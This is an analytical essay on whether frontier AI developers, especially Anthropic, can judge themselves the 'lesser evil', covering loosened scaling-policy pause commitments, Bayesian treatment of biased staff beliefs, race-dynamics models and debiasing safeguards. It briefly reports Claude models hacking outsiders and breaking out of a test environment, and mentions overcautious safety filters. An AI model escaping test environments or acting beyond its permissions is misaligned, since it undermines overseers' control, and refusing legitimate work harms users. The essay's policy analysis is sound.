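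The commitment had always contained an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace how it grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception had therefore widened to cover ordinary competitors before Anthropic dropped the rule, and this looks more like moral seduction than anything else in the policy's history does.

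Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

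That last reason is the lesser-evil claim. The pause commitment was supposed to limit Anthropic in a race with its rivals, but Anthropic removed it because of what those rivals might do. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives a more personal defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and regards it as learning from design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this without stopping development, possibly for years. He expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its rivals.

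He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have been extremely damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he expects it to be more honest in its risk reports now that a frightening conclusion won't automatically trigger a pause.

Karnofsky describes, as an insider, how a conflict of interest distorts judgment. He may be right that removing the penalty reduces the distortion, but it does so by making the judgment matter less. An outside judge could have removed some of the same pressure while keeping the penalty. He thinks outside review is promising but difficult, partly because Anthropic's employees might donate to the nonprofits most able to do it.

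Karnofsky has a large stake because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. He worked on them with the nonprofit METR, and an early METR proposal already included an exception for reckless rivals, so he didn't invent that part of the argument when the rule became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it. They argue that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third, because a company that plans to use the exception has a reason to argue that it is adding little risk. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own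 promises without offering anything in return.

Their three options leave out some intermediate ones that they themselves suggest. Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on safety, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, and neither would have meant losing the race.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. One of them, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He had warned them that they could never secure their models against governments and would have to change the rule, and he says almost all of them dismissed the warning.

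His account, if accurate, is better evidence of a shared bias than the change itself. Employees were confident about a difficult technical goal, an outsider with less expertise told them it was unrealistic, and Anthropic eventually agreed with the outsider. But people remember their correct predictions better than their failed ones. When the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that events had again vindicated his cynicism, a reader quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reasonably asked where he had made the prediction.

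### The same exception at OpenAI

OpenAI made a comparable change before Anthropic did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed OpenAI to release only models it rated medium risk or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI added the clause that lets it relax some requirements if a rival is less careful. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly announce the adjustment. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk.

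According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Google DeepMind's chief executive and Amodei both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Several companies may reach the same conclusion because they face the same real pressure, but they also all benefit from that conclusion, so their agreement proves little. Each company's exception to its safety commitments also helps justify the others'. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, Anthropic won't commit to the strictest safeguards unless its rivals adopt them, and each can sincerely say it is only responding to the others.

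### Telling drift from learning

A company that learns will change its rules, sometimes in its own favor. Self-serving drift should look different from learning over a long enough period. The company would mostly loosen its rules, it would do so shortly before they became expensive to follow, and its reasons would support loosening rules but not tightening them.

Anthropic's record is mixed by this standard. The small revisions of 2024 and 2025 look somewhat like drift. Version 3.0 looks less like it, because Anthropic announced a large change, admitted that the old design had failed, and acted before any model made the change necessary. Moral seduction works by letting people avoid such admissions. However, Anthropic has reconsidered its safety rules much more openly than its decision to stay at the frontier, so if it has become unable to admit a mistake, the mistake is more likely to involve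 that decision.

Anthropic's stated reasons can also be tested against its later behavior. If it dropped the pause commitment because governments wouldn't act and tests were ambiguous, it should be willing to restore something similar once governments act or the tests improve. Karnofsky says he can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be right, and that he keeps a private document about them. Publishing it would let outsiders check whether the conditions changed as they came closer to being met.

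Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already promises to delay development if the company has a highly capable model, can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The contents of version 3.4, the latest, still list a section of commitments related to competitors. But Anthropic decides for itself how close its rivals are. Its employees have strong reasons to overestimate OpenAI's progress, and an employee who did so would not think the condition about competitors had been met.

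Anthropic has shown some evidence of learning since February. It finished one of its new safety goals, an automated way of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). On November 30 it delayed the release of its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while calling for federal pauses in training, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

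Six weeks is short, and delaying a release isn't the same as pausing training. The delay also may not have cost shareholders anything, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei has said he could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's progress by January. If an extension would put OpenAI in the lead, his decision will be much better evidence than the first six weeks.

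## What suspected bias means for the truth of the claim and for the decision

Even if Anthropic's staff are as biased as the auditors and the E-Settle agents were, Anthropic could still be the most careful developer. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known in philosophy as the *genetic fallacy*. A father may think his daughter is the best violinist in her orchestra only because she is his daughter, but she may still be the best.

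If a man would call a musician the best in her orchestra even if she were third best, his opinion carries almost no information, and the orchestra shouldn't promote her because of it. Likewise, if the staff of an AI company are biased, their belief that the company is the lesser evil may be nearly worthless as evidence.

### What a biased belief is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much bias costs. Suppose exactly one of the five frontier developers is the most careful, and an outsider has no idea which, so she gives each a 1 in 5 chance. She then learns that Google DeepMind's staff believe theirs is the one. If staff hold that belief 95% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the probability that they are right is

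(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 23%

The table shows the result for less biased staff too. All the rates are invented.

| How often staff believe it when it is false | Chance it is true if they believe it | Chance it is true if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22.9% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 32.2% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 1.5% |

An outsider who was 54% confident in the claim because she assumed the staff were fairly objective should drop to 23% when she finds out how biased they are. She shouldn't drop below the 20% she started with. People make that mistake when they say that a company believes something only because it benefits from believing it, and then treat the belief as refuted.

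She could also start higher than 20%. If she has read every company's safety reports and already thinks there is a 60% chance that Anthropic is the most careful, learning that its very biased staff believe this would raise her estimate to 64%, so nearly all of her confidence would come from the reports.

A company's doubt that it is the most careful is much more informative than its belief that it is. If DeepMind's staff concluded that some other company was more careful, the outsider should lower the probability that DeepMind is the most careful from 20% to about 6%, even at the most biased rates in the table. At those rates, about four of the five companies would think themselves the most careful, so it isn't surprising that several seem to. Asking a thousand employees instead of ten wouldn't help much, because the company has mostly hired and kept people who accept the claim.

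The belief could even count slightly against a company. Careful people worry about what they have missed, so perhaps staff at the most careful developer would think their company the best only 70% of the time, while staff at other developers would think this of their own company 80% of the time. In that case, learning that a company's staff think it the best would lower the probability that it is the most careful from 20% to 18%.

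### Calling the other side biased

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what people report by attributing a bias to them. He asks whether, and how often, this can make it rational to keep a belief that others dispute. Suppose an OpenAI researcher hears that an Anthropic researcher ranks OpenAI third. She could easily debunk him because he has friends, shares and a self-image at stake, but she has the same things at stake. To keep her own ranking on these grounds, she needs some reason to think that he is more biased than she is, and people are bad at judging that. Without such a reason, she should discount both opinions, which leaves her about where she would have been if neither of them had given one.

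The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in his book *Bias* (2022) that judgments of bias depend heavily on what a person already believes about the subject. Someone who is sure that Anthropic is the most careful company will think anyone who ranks it third is mistaken, and biased if their mistakes keep going the same way. So an accusation of bias often just repeats the original disagreement. Kelly also argues that biased people can know things, and this seems right. A safety engineer who badly wants her employer's model to pass a test can still read the result correctly.

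Bias does less harm to an argument than to an opinion, because other people can check the argument. If an Anthropic employee says "trust me, we're more careful," the listener needs to know how biased she is, but he can look up a claim that Anthropic tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons and a rival doesn't. The important part of the lesser-evil claim is how a company's taking part in AI development affects everyone else, and people have to rely on trust for that because they can't look it up.

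Some arguments are also equally available to everyone, whether or not they are right. The writer Scott Alexander defends one in *Against SURA* (October 2026), which opposes the view "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness." He prefers a global pause but wants a backup plan in case nobody can get one. Under that plan, companies that take AI safety seriously would get as far ahead as possible, stop together just before AI becomes superintelligent, and use their lead to work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend. They would release the result at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

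Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) by comparing Alexander's plan with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. He found Alexander much wiser in tone but thought the two plans amounted to the same thing: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. Years earlier, Alexander had contrasted logical debate, which favors whoever is right, with weapons such as violence, which work equally well for either side. Buterin thinks the backup plan is closer to violence than to debate in this respect.

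People say "we are the good guys" at nearly the same rate whether or not it is true, so by Bayes' rule, hearing it should barely change what we believe. Alexander's plan has a developer stop and spend its lead on alignment, which a developer that only wanted to win wouldn't do. That step would distinguish between companies, but nobody will see whether a company takes it until very late.

### The evidence in Anthropic's favor

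Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic is that frontier developers are well placed to do certain useful things, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. This argument doesn't rely on the staff's opinion of themselves. The useful things include doing alignment research on the most advanced models, publishing demonstrations of alarming behavior, promoting good industry norms, supporting regulation and pauses, and "freaking out at the right time." He thinks the good these do currently outweighs Anthropic's contribution to the race, though he is wary of stories in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

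Carlsmith is also harsher about Anthropic than most of its defenders. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic itself could well cause that. He believes no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the current risk, so the only viable defense of building it is that somebody else otherwise might. His case therefore depends entirely on the lesser-evil claim, whereas Amodei has other reasons for building it.

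One objection is that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone does better if all hold back but each is tempted not to. On this view, a company should act as it wants every company to act, and so should stop. Carlsmith answers that some developers say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so one company's restraint wouldn't be part of any common policy. That answer depends on believing those developers, and it gives an Anthropic employee another reason to think the worst of them.

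He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, but he cautions that a fair version of this thought experiment has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some of them might be doing safety research at Google DeepMind or advising governments. Leaving out that work makes Anthropic look more useful than it is.

Carlsmith also separates the company's decision from his own. Someone who joins a harmful organization will by default strengthen it, but a particular job can have the opposite effect. He thinks some safety researchers are right to work at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful on balance. A person can therefore doubt a company's lesser-evil claim and still have a good reason to work there. This argument is very easy to abuse, since nearly anyone can think of a way their own job helps.

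Amodei made the fullest public defense of Anthropic's record in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had asked what Anthropic even was and listed nine things that troubled him. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and the reply.

| Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house chip team; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks; huge spending on speeding up AI research | This is ordinary business and older than his call to pace the frontier |
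| The safety policy no longer commits Anthropic to pausing; a weaker compliance framework doesn't bind its internal use of models | The company needs flexibility |
| A letter to Congress played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders; someone remarked that "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill would override much state law | The company could have handled these better |

Amodei countered with his own list of choices from the past year that he says improved safety and required large sacrifices from Anthropic. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, when supporting regulation was politically risky for the company, and he says it wanted a stronger version than the one that passed. It put aggressive filters on its models to stop people from making biological weapons, delayed its Mythos model, fought with the Pentagon, supported export controls and refused to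 sell to companies based in China. He wrote that these choices "far outweigh the list you've made."

A developer's sacrifices are much better evidence than its staff's beliefs. If the most careful developer would make some sacrifice 60% of the time and a less careful one only 20% of the time, seeing a developer make it should raise an outsider's estimate that this developer is the most careful from 20% to 43%. At the most biased rates, the sincere belief of thousands of staff raised that estimate by only three points.

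The items aren't equally good evidence, though. A company that cared only about profit might also support export controls, because they hurt its Chinese competitors. Profit is a less likely explanation for refusing Chinese customers or annoying biologists with overcautious filters. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of the choices was a scheme, but says other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. To show that Anthropic is the most careful developer, Amodei would also need a list of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others gave up in the same year.

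His answer to the first four criticisms seems right but incomplete. Buying chips and using Claude to build the next Claude aren't evidence that Anthropic is careless, but they do speed up the race, and even a careful company has to make up for that before it does any net good.

The letter to Congress attributed the hacking to a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals," a statement Anthropic later walked back. The company had a direct interest in the misconfiguration explanation, but honest people also make this kind of mistake under time pressure, and one letter can't show whether bias was the cause.

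The draft bill is more ambiguous. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company was translating published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices. He says it took the risk thresholds from California law and planned to leave states a clearer role. The draft would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic seemed to be prioritizing its business interests, and that the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards. But someone with no stake in AI could also worry about giving officials that power.

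### The critics, and what they stand to gain

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you would build it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that task has an even greater duty to do everything they can "to *change the circumstances*."

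That is a useful standard, because a company can meet it without proving that it is the lesser evil. A developer that sincerely regrets having to race should work very hard to make the race unnecessary, even if an agreement would mean losing its lead, while one that mostly likes winning would accept the race as unavoidable. Carlsmith largely agrees with Soares here. He thinks that a wiser world wouldn't let any company build superintelligence yet, and that Anthropic should support efforts to make sure nobody does. They differ mainly on whether Anthropic can be trusted to help from the inside.

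Soares thinks Amodei fails the test. He cites a September 2026 interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon's resignation wasn't mainly about Anthropic, a claim Coxon denied almost immediately. An evasive answer on television is fairly weak evidence, given that Amodei has published long essays about these risks and called for the industry to slow down.

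On November 18, 2026, a broader group attacked Anthropic's reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about, trading on its safety branding, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety announced the statement before the IPO in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), and Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the statement appeared a day before the shares began trading. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told the press that the signers disagree about nearly everything else but all worry about a company that thinks "its own dominance is the greater good."

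None of this contradicts the claim that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The statement's introduction says that its rivals are racing too, and singles out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. Anthropic could be the safest of five companies and still be unsafe. The statement disputes that being the safest is reason enough to let Anthropic accumulate power.

Many of the signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company, River AI, and co-founded xAI. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download, so rules restricting open models could hurt it. George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon run companies that make AI hardware. Leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI also signed, and they would find it awkward to tell their supporters that a frontier developer was doing a good job. Soares and Hendrycks both signed, and Hendrycks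 has been an adviser to xAI for a token salary.

These interests should be treated the same way as Anthropic's. A campaigner who wants every frontier developer to stop would sign whether Anthropic was the most careful of the five or the least, so her signature is almost no evidence of how Anthropic ranks. The charges may still be true, and anyone can check some of them, such as whether Anthropic weakened its pledges (it did loosen several).

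The variety of the signers makes a single shared bias less likely. Verdon wants AI development to go faster and PauseAI wants it to stop, so they can't both be signing out of the same interest. But each can find something in the text to agree with, since someone who hates regulation can sign because of the lobbying and someone who fears superintelligence can sign because of the racing. The three Fields medalists on the list have no obvious commercial stake, but their skill in mathematics doesn't give them much insight into Anthropic's safety testing.

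### How large an error it takes

The decision to take part depends on more than the ranking. Let *r*_rival be the chance of catastrophe if the rival leads, and *r*_own the chance if one's own company leads. Let *q* be the chance that joining displaces the rival, and *a* the risk that joining adds by speeding up the race. Without the company, the risk is *r*_rival. With it, the risk is

*q* × *r*_own + (1 − *q*) × *r*_rival + *a*

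This is lower than *r*_rival only if

*q*(*r*_rival − *r*_own) > *a*

Suppose the rival's risk is 20%, the company has a 20% chance of displacing it, and a faster race adds one percentage point. If the company's own risk is 10%, the chance of displacing the rival cuts the total by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so joining the race lowers it from 20% to 19%. If the company's own risk is 17%, the cut is only 0.6 points, and joining raises the total to 20.4%. Joining lowers the total only if the company's own risk is below 15%. In both cases the staff would be right that their company is more careful than its rival.

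(For the invented company A, which raised the risk to 20.6%, the left side was 1.5 points and *a* was 2.1.)

If an employee believes her company's risk is 10%, her estimate would have to be off by five percentage points before the decision changed. That margin is less safe than it looks, because all four numbers are guesses and self-interest biases them all in the same direction. The table shows how far each number would have to move by itself to cancel the benefit, and a set of smaller changes that together would reverse it.

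| Estimate | What the employee believes | Break-even if only this is wrong | Slightly less flattering figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own company's risk | 10% | 15% | 12% |
| Rival's risk | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Chance of displacing the rival | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Risk added by a faster race | 1 point | 2 points | 1.25 points |

With the figures in the last column, the left side is 0.16 × 6 = 0.96 points, which is less than 1.25. None of those changes would matter much alone, and no reasonable critic could call any of the employee's original guesses dishonest.

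The sensible response is to correct the estimates for likely bias and redo the calculation. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that she has underestimated her company's risk by eight percentage points. Her best estimate is then 14%, the left side is 1.2 points, and joining is still barely worth it. If she makes similar corrections to the other three estimates, it almost certainly won't be. Joining a company with a 2% risk when its rival's is 40% would be worth it even after heavy corrections, so suspected bias matters most when the decision is close.

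Being only a little more careful than a rival is therefore a poor standard, and one former employee's account suggests that Anthropic relies on it. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) writes that the organization accumulates power on the condition that it and others can keep seeing it as good, or at least as no worse than Sam Altman. He also thinks that many people there sincerely pursue the good and that the company has made serious sacrifices. But if he is right about the condition, a company that could safely look better than OpenAI at a risk of 17% would have little incentive to get to 10%. Vendrov left about three years before he wrote this, when the company was much smaller.

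The benefit of leading also depends on how long the lead is. In Alexander's plan, *r*_own is low because the careful companies use their lead to work on alignment. CA23 (2026) predicts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous post, that Anthropic will have less than a month for this. If one month of alignment work would lower the risk only from 20% to 18%, the company fails the test in the example even if it is sincere. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's and thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

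The case could still hold if that last possibility is true. Amodei's "Race to the Top" in effect claims that *a* is negative, because rivals copy enough of Anthropic's precautions to outweigh the extra hurry. If so, the inequality holds even when *r*_own equals *r*_rival, and Anthropic wouldn't have to be more careful than anyone. Its effect on rivals then matters more than its own virtue, but its staff can observe their colleagues' virtue much more easily than they can observe that effect.

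For a company that is already in the race, *a* should cover only the acceleration still to come.

### How distrust makes the race more dangerous

The inequality treats *r*_own as a fixed property of a company, but a company may take fewer precautions when it is afraid of losing. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if it wins. Less safety makes a team faster, and skipping every precaution speeds it up as much as one more unit of skill would.

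The model includes a number, *e*, for the *enmity* between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and explains that *e* runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*. So a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own when *e* is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is 0.3 units ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by going just below *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.3 to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stays put only if

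*s* ≤ 0.3 / *e*

With the teams' skills held constant, the leader can take every precaution and still win when enmity is 0.3 or less. At an enmity of 0.5, it can win only by lowering its safety level to 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. At full enmity, the chance is 70%.

The enmity that matters here is the trailing team's. If OpenAI leads and Anthropic's staff think an OpenAI victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, OpenAI has to cut corners to stay ahead. That makes OpenAI more dangerous, and Anthropic's staff can point to the corners it cut. A low opinion of a rival is therefore partly self-fulfilling, but it can also be correct, since a rival might use a safe and obedient AI to seize power.

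Armstrong and colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. That is a reason to expect *a* to be positive when another company joins. But their model is very simple, since each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to what the others do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development and could react as the race went on. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race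 lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The more interesting results came from looking through the data afterwards, so they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

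In that later analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds roughly 80% to 90% higher in the fullest models (*p* = .001 or .002). The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = .048) and not significant in another (*p* = .113). Among people who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead seemed to make little difference or slightly encourage them to continue in the same models.

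The setback in this game also hit only the player who had taken the risk. Nobody could cause a disaster for everyone, or justify an Unsafe choice by saying that the opponent would be worse, so the experiment can't test the lesser-evil claim. But it suggests that how careful a company is depends partly on what its rivals are doing. If Anthropic estimates its own risk from how it behaves when its rivals are being careful, the estimate may be too low for a week when OpenAI launches something reckless.

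The same result gives Amodei's strategy a little support. If people copy unsafe choices and are more willing to return to Safe after an opponent chooses it, one careful company could make the others more careful. But executives with billions of dollars at stake may not behave like participants in a short game.

In a newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when companies would hold back even if they cared only about profit. Two firms can each choose at any moment how fast to advance. Safety research progresses at a steady speed, slower than firms in an all-out race. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

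Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. Racing is then worse for both if it brings an effective disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. They might still race, because each gains from being ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing forever is stable but a permanent joint slowdown isn't. When the risk is high, the pacing strategy is stable instead of all-out racing. In between, either can last, and what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other.

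In that middle range, "someone will build it anyway" can be true just because everyone believes it. If employees at Anthropic and OpenAI each expect the other company to race regardless, they have good reason to race too, although both companies would be better off if both slowed down. Underestimating the danger also makes racing look more attractive than it is, so ordinary optimism could keep both firms racing.

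Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, and safety progresses at the same rate whatever they do. The model leaves out Anthropic's main argument for being at the frontier, that its research there speeds up safety progress, and Carlsmith's worry about developers who would never slow down. But the model's firms also don't care at all about the people a disaster would kill. If real companies care even a little, holding back should be easier than the model implies.

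The two models also have different implications for secrecy. *Racing to the precipice* finds that information about other teams increases the danger, since a runner-up that knows it is close has a reason to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh find that a slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. The second result seems more relevant once companies are trying to slow down together, as several of their leaders say they want to. With less secrecy, an employee who suspects that OpenAI is secretly racing could check its progress, which would be a better basis for the decision than her opinion of Altman.

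## Safeguards inside a company

An AI company can't stop its staff from wanting a particular answer, but it can change how they reach one. The experiments suggest intervening before people know which answer would suit them, or while they are still weighing the evidence. AI companies have put more effort into boards and committees that can overrule management after it has decided.

### Disclosing the conflict

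The easiest safeguard is for people with a stake to disclose it. Listeners then know to trust the speaker less, which helps if they know how much less, but disclosure doesn't block any step of the bias itself.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosing advisors' conflicts of interest protects the people they advise. Students guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw briefly from a distance, with advice from other students who could look more closely. Advisors who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisors who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20 if the guessers didn't know this, and about $24 if they did. The guessers who knew discounted the advice too little, so they guessed about $18, compared with $17 for those who didn't know, and earned less money.

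Cain and colleagues suggested that advisors may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they hear, or because they feel entitled to mislead someone they have warned, which would be a kind of moral licensing. Moral licensing has replicated so poorly that deliberate exaggeration seems the more likely explanation. If so, the experiment is better evidence about a company's spokespeople than about an engineer who believes what she says.

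Disclosure worked better in some later experiments. In 2011 the same three researchers found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw unbiased advice beside it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein reported that advisors who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one if they could. Disclosure may therefore do more good before someone accepts shares than afterwards, although Carlsmith described his conflict openly and still took the equity.

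Anthropic's securities filings now publicly disclose what its founders own. But a reader who knows that an Anthropic researcher has shares doesn't know how much they have shifted her opinion. The E-Settle agents badly underestimated their own bias, which suggests that she doesn't know either.

### Judging a plan before learning whose it is

A better safeguard is to have people judge the evidence before they learn what they stand to gain. In the commission experiment by Saccardo and Serra-Garcia, this reduced the share of advisors who recommended the wrong product from 79% to 62%. Advisors who saw the commission and the evidence on the same screen behaved much like those who saw the commission first. So reminding people to look at the evidence carefully probably isn't enough if they already know what they stand to gain.

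Their explanation is that people pay more attention to whatever they see first. An advisor can put an unwelcome draw out of her mind only if she could plausibly have missed it. Suppose that half of all draws conflict with her 15-cent commission, and that knowingly giving bad advice would trouble her conscience by anything from nothing to 20 cents' worth. In their model, if she normally takes in the draw half the time, she can ignore every unwelcome one and still recommend the paid product without a qualm. If she takes it in 80% of the time, she can ignore only half of the unwelcome draws. Any more than that, and having no memory of the draw would itself start to look like bad news. (All of these numbers except the commission are invented.)

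The order in which advisors saw the commission and the evidence also affected those who would have chosen the other order. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisors pick an order but didn't always give them the one they picked. Among advisors who got their choice, those who wanted to see the commission first recommended the product that paid the commission 19 to 20 percentage points more often than those who wanted to see the evidence first. The gap disappeared among advisors who didn't get their choice.

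A company should require everyone to see the evidence first, because the people who would choose to do so need the rule least. Advisors who chose to see the evidence first made less selfish choices in a separate task. In another task, 54.5% of them chose to learn their commission only after giving their advice, compared with 31% of the other advisors.

An AI company could have its employees score safety plans without knowing who wrote them. For example, managers at Anthropic could give an engineer two unlabeled plans for handling a model that can help design viruses, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, and record her scores before telling her which is which. She might recognize Anthropic's plan, so someone would have to pick plans she hadn't worked on and rewrite both in the same format. No frontier developer has publicly described doing this.

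Developers' safety frameworks fix some criteria in advance by listing capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards on their own models, but none of the five has published what would convince it that a rival is more careful. Anthropic could commit in writing in January to comparing how many planned tests each company finished before launch, how long each used a model internally before testing it, and how many serious incidents outsiders discovered first. If OpenAI did better on most of these by December, Anthropic's staff couldn't easily decide that something else had mattered all along. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants stopped favoring the male police chief when they had to commit to criteria beforehand.

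A company that writes its own criteria can rewrite them, as Anthropic has done with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) may be harder to change quietly, because the company plans to publish a report every year. Anthropic grades its progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith." If next year's report uses the same goals, readers can compare the two. Still, Anthropic chose the goals and did the grading, and none of the goals is to be more careful than its rivals.

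### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The court-case experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff has the most encouraging result. When both sides first listed the weaknesses in their own case, their guesses about the judge's award differed by $4,674 on average, compared with $21,783 without the exercise. One of 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with nine of 26 without it. While people are weighing the evidence, the exercise makes them look for facts they would otherwise skim over.

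Not every exercise works, though. According to Babcock and Loewenstein's review, having students write the best case for the other side did little. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found something similar in *Considering the Opposite*, which revisited the experiment on death penalty research. People were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, but not when told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. An OpenAI employee who reads that Claude broke out of a test environment could ask herself what she would have said if one of OpenAI's models had done it.

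Anthropic's leaders could likewise list the weaknesses in their claim to be the lesser evil. They might write that Claude pushed OpenAI to hurry, that they can't name a safety practice that a rival adopted only because of them, and that their estimate of OpenAI's recklessness dates mostly from 2020. Campaigners who think Anthropic should stop could do the same for their own view. But the students' exercise took a few minutes and concerned a stranger's motorcycle accident, and nobody has tested whether it works on people who have spent five years building a company.

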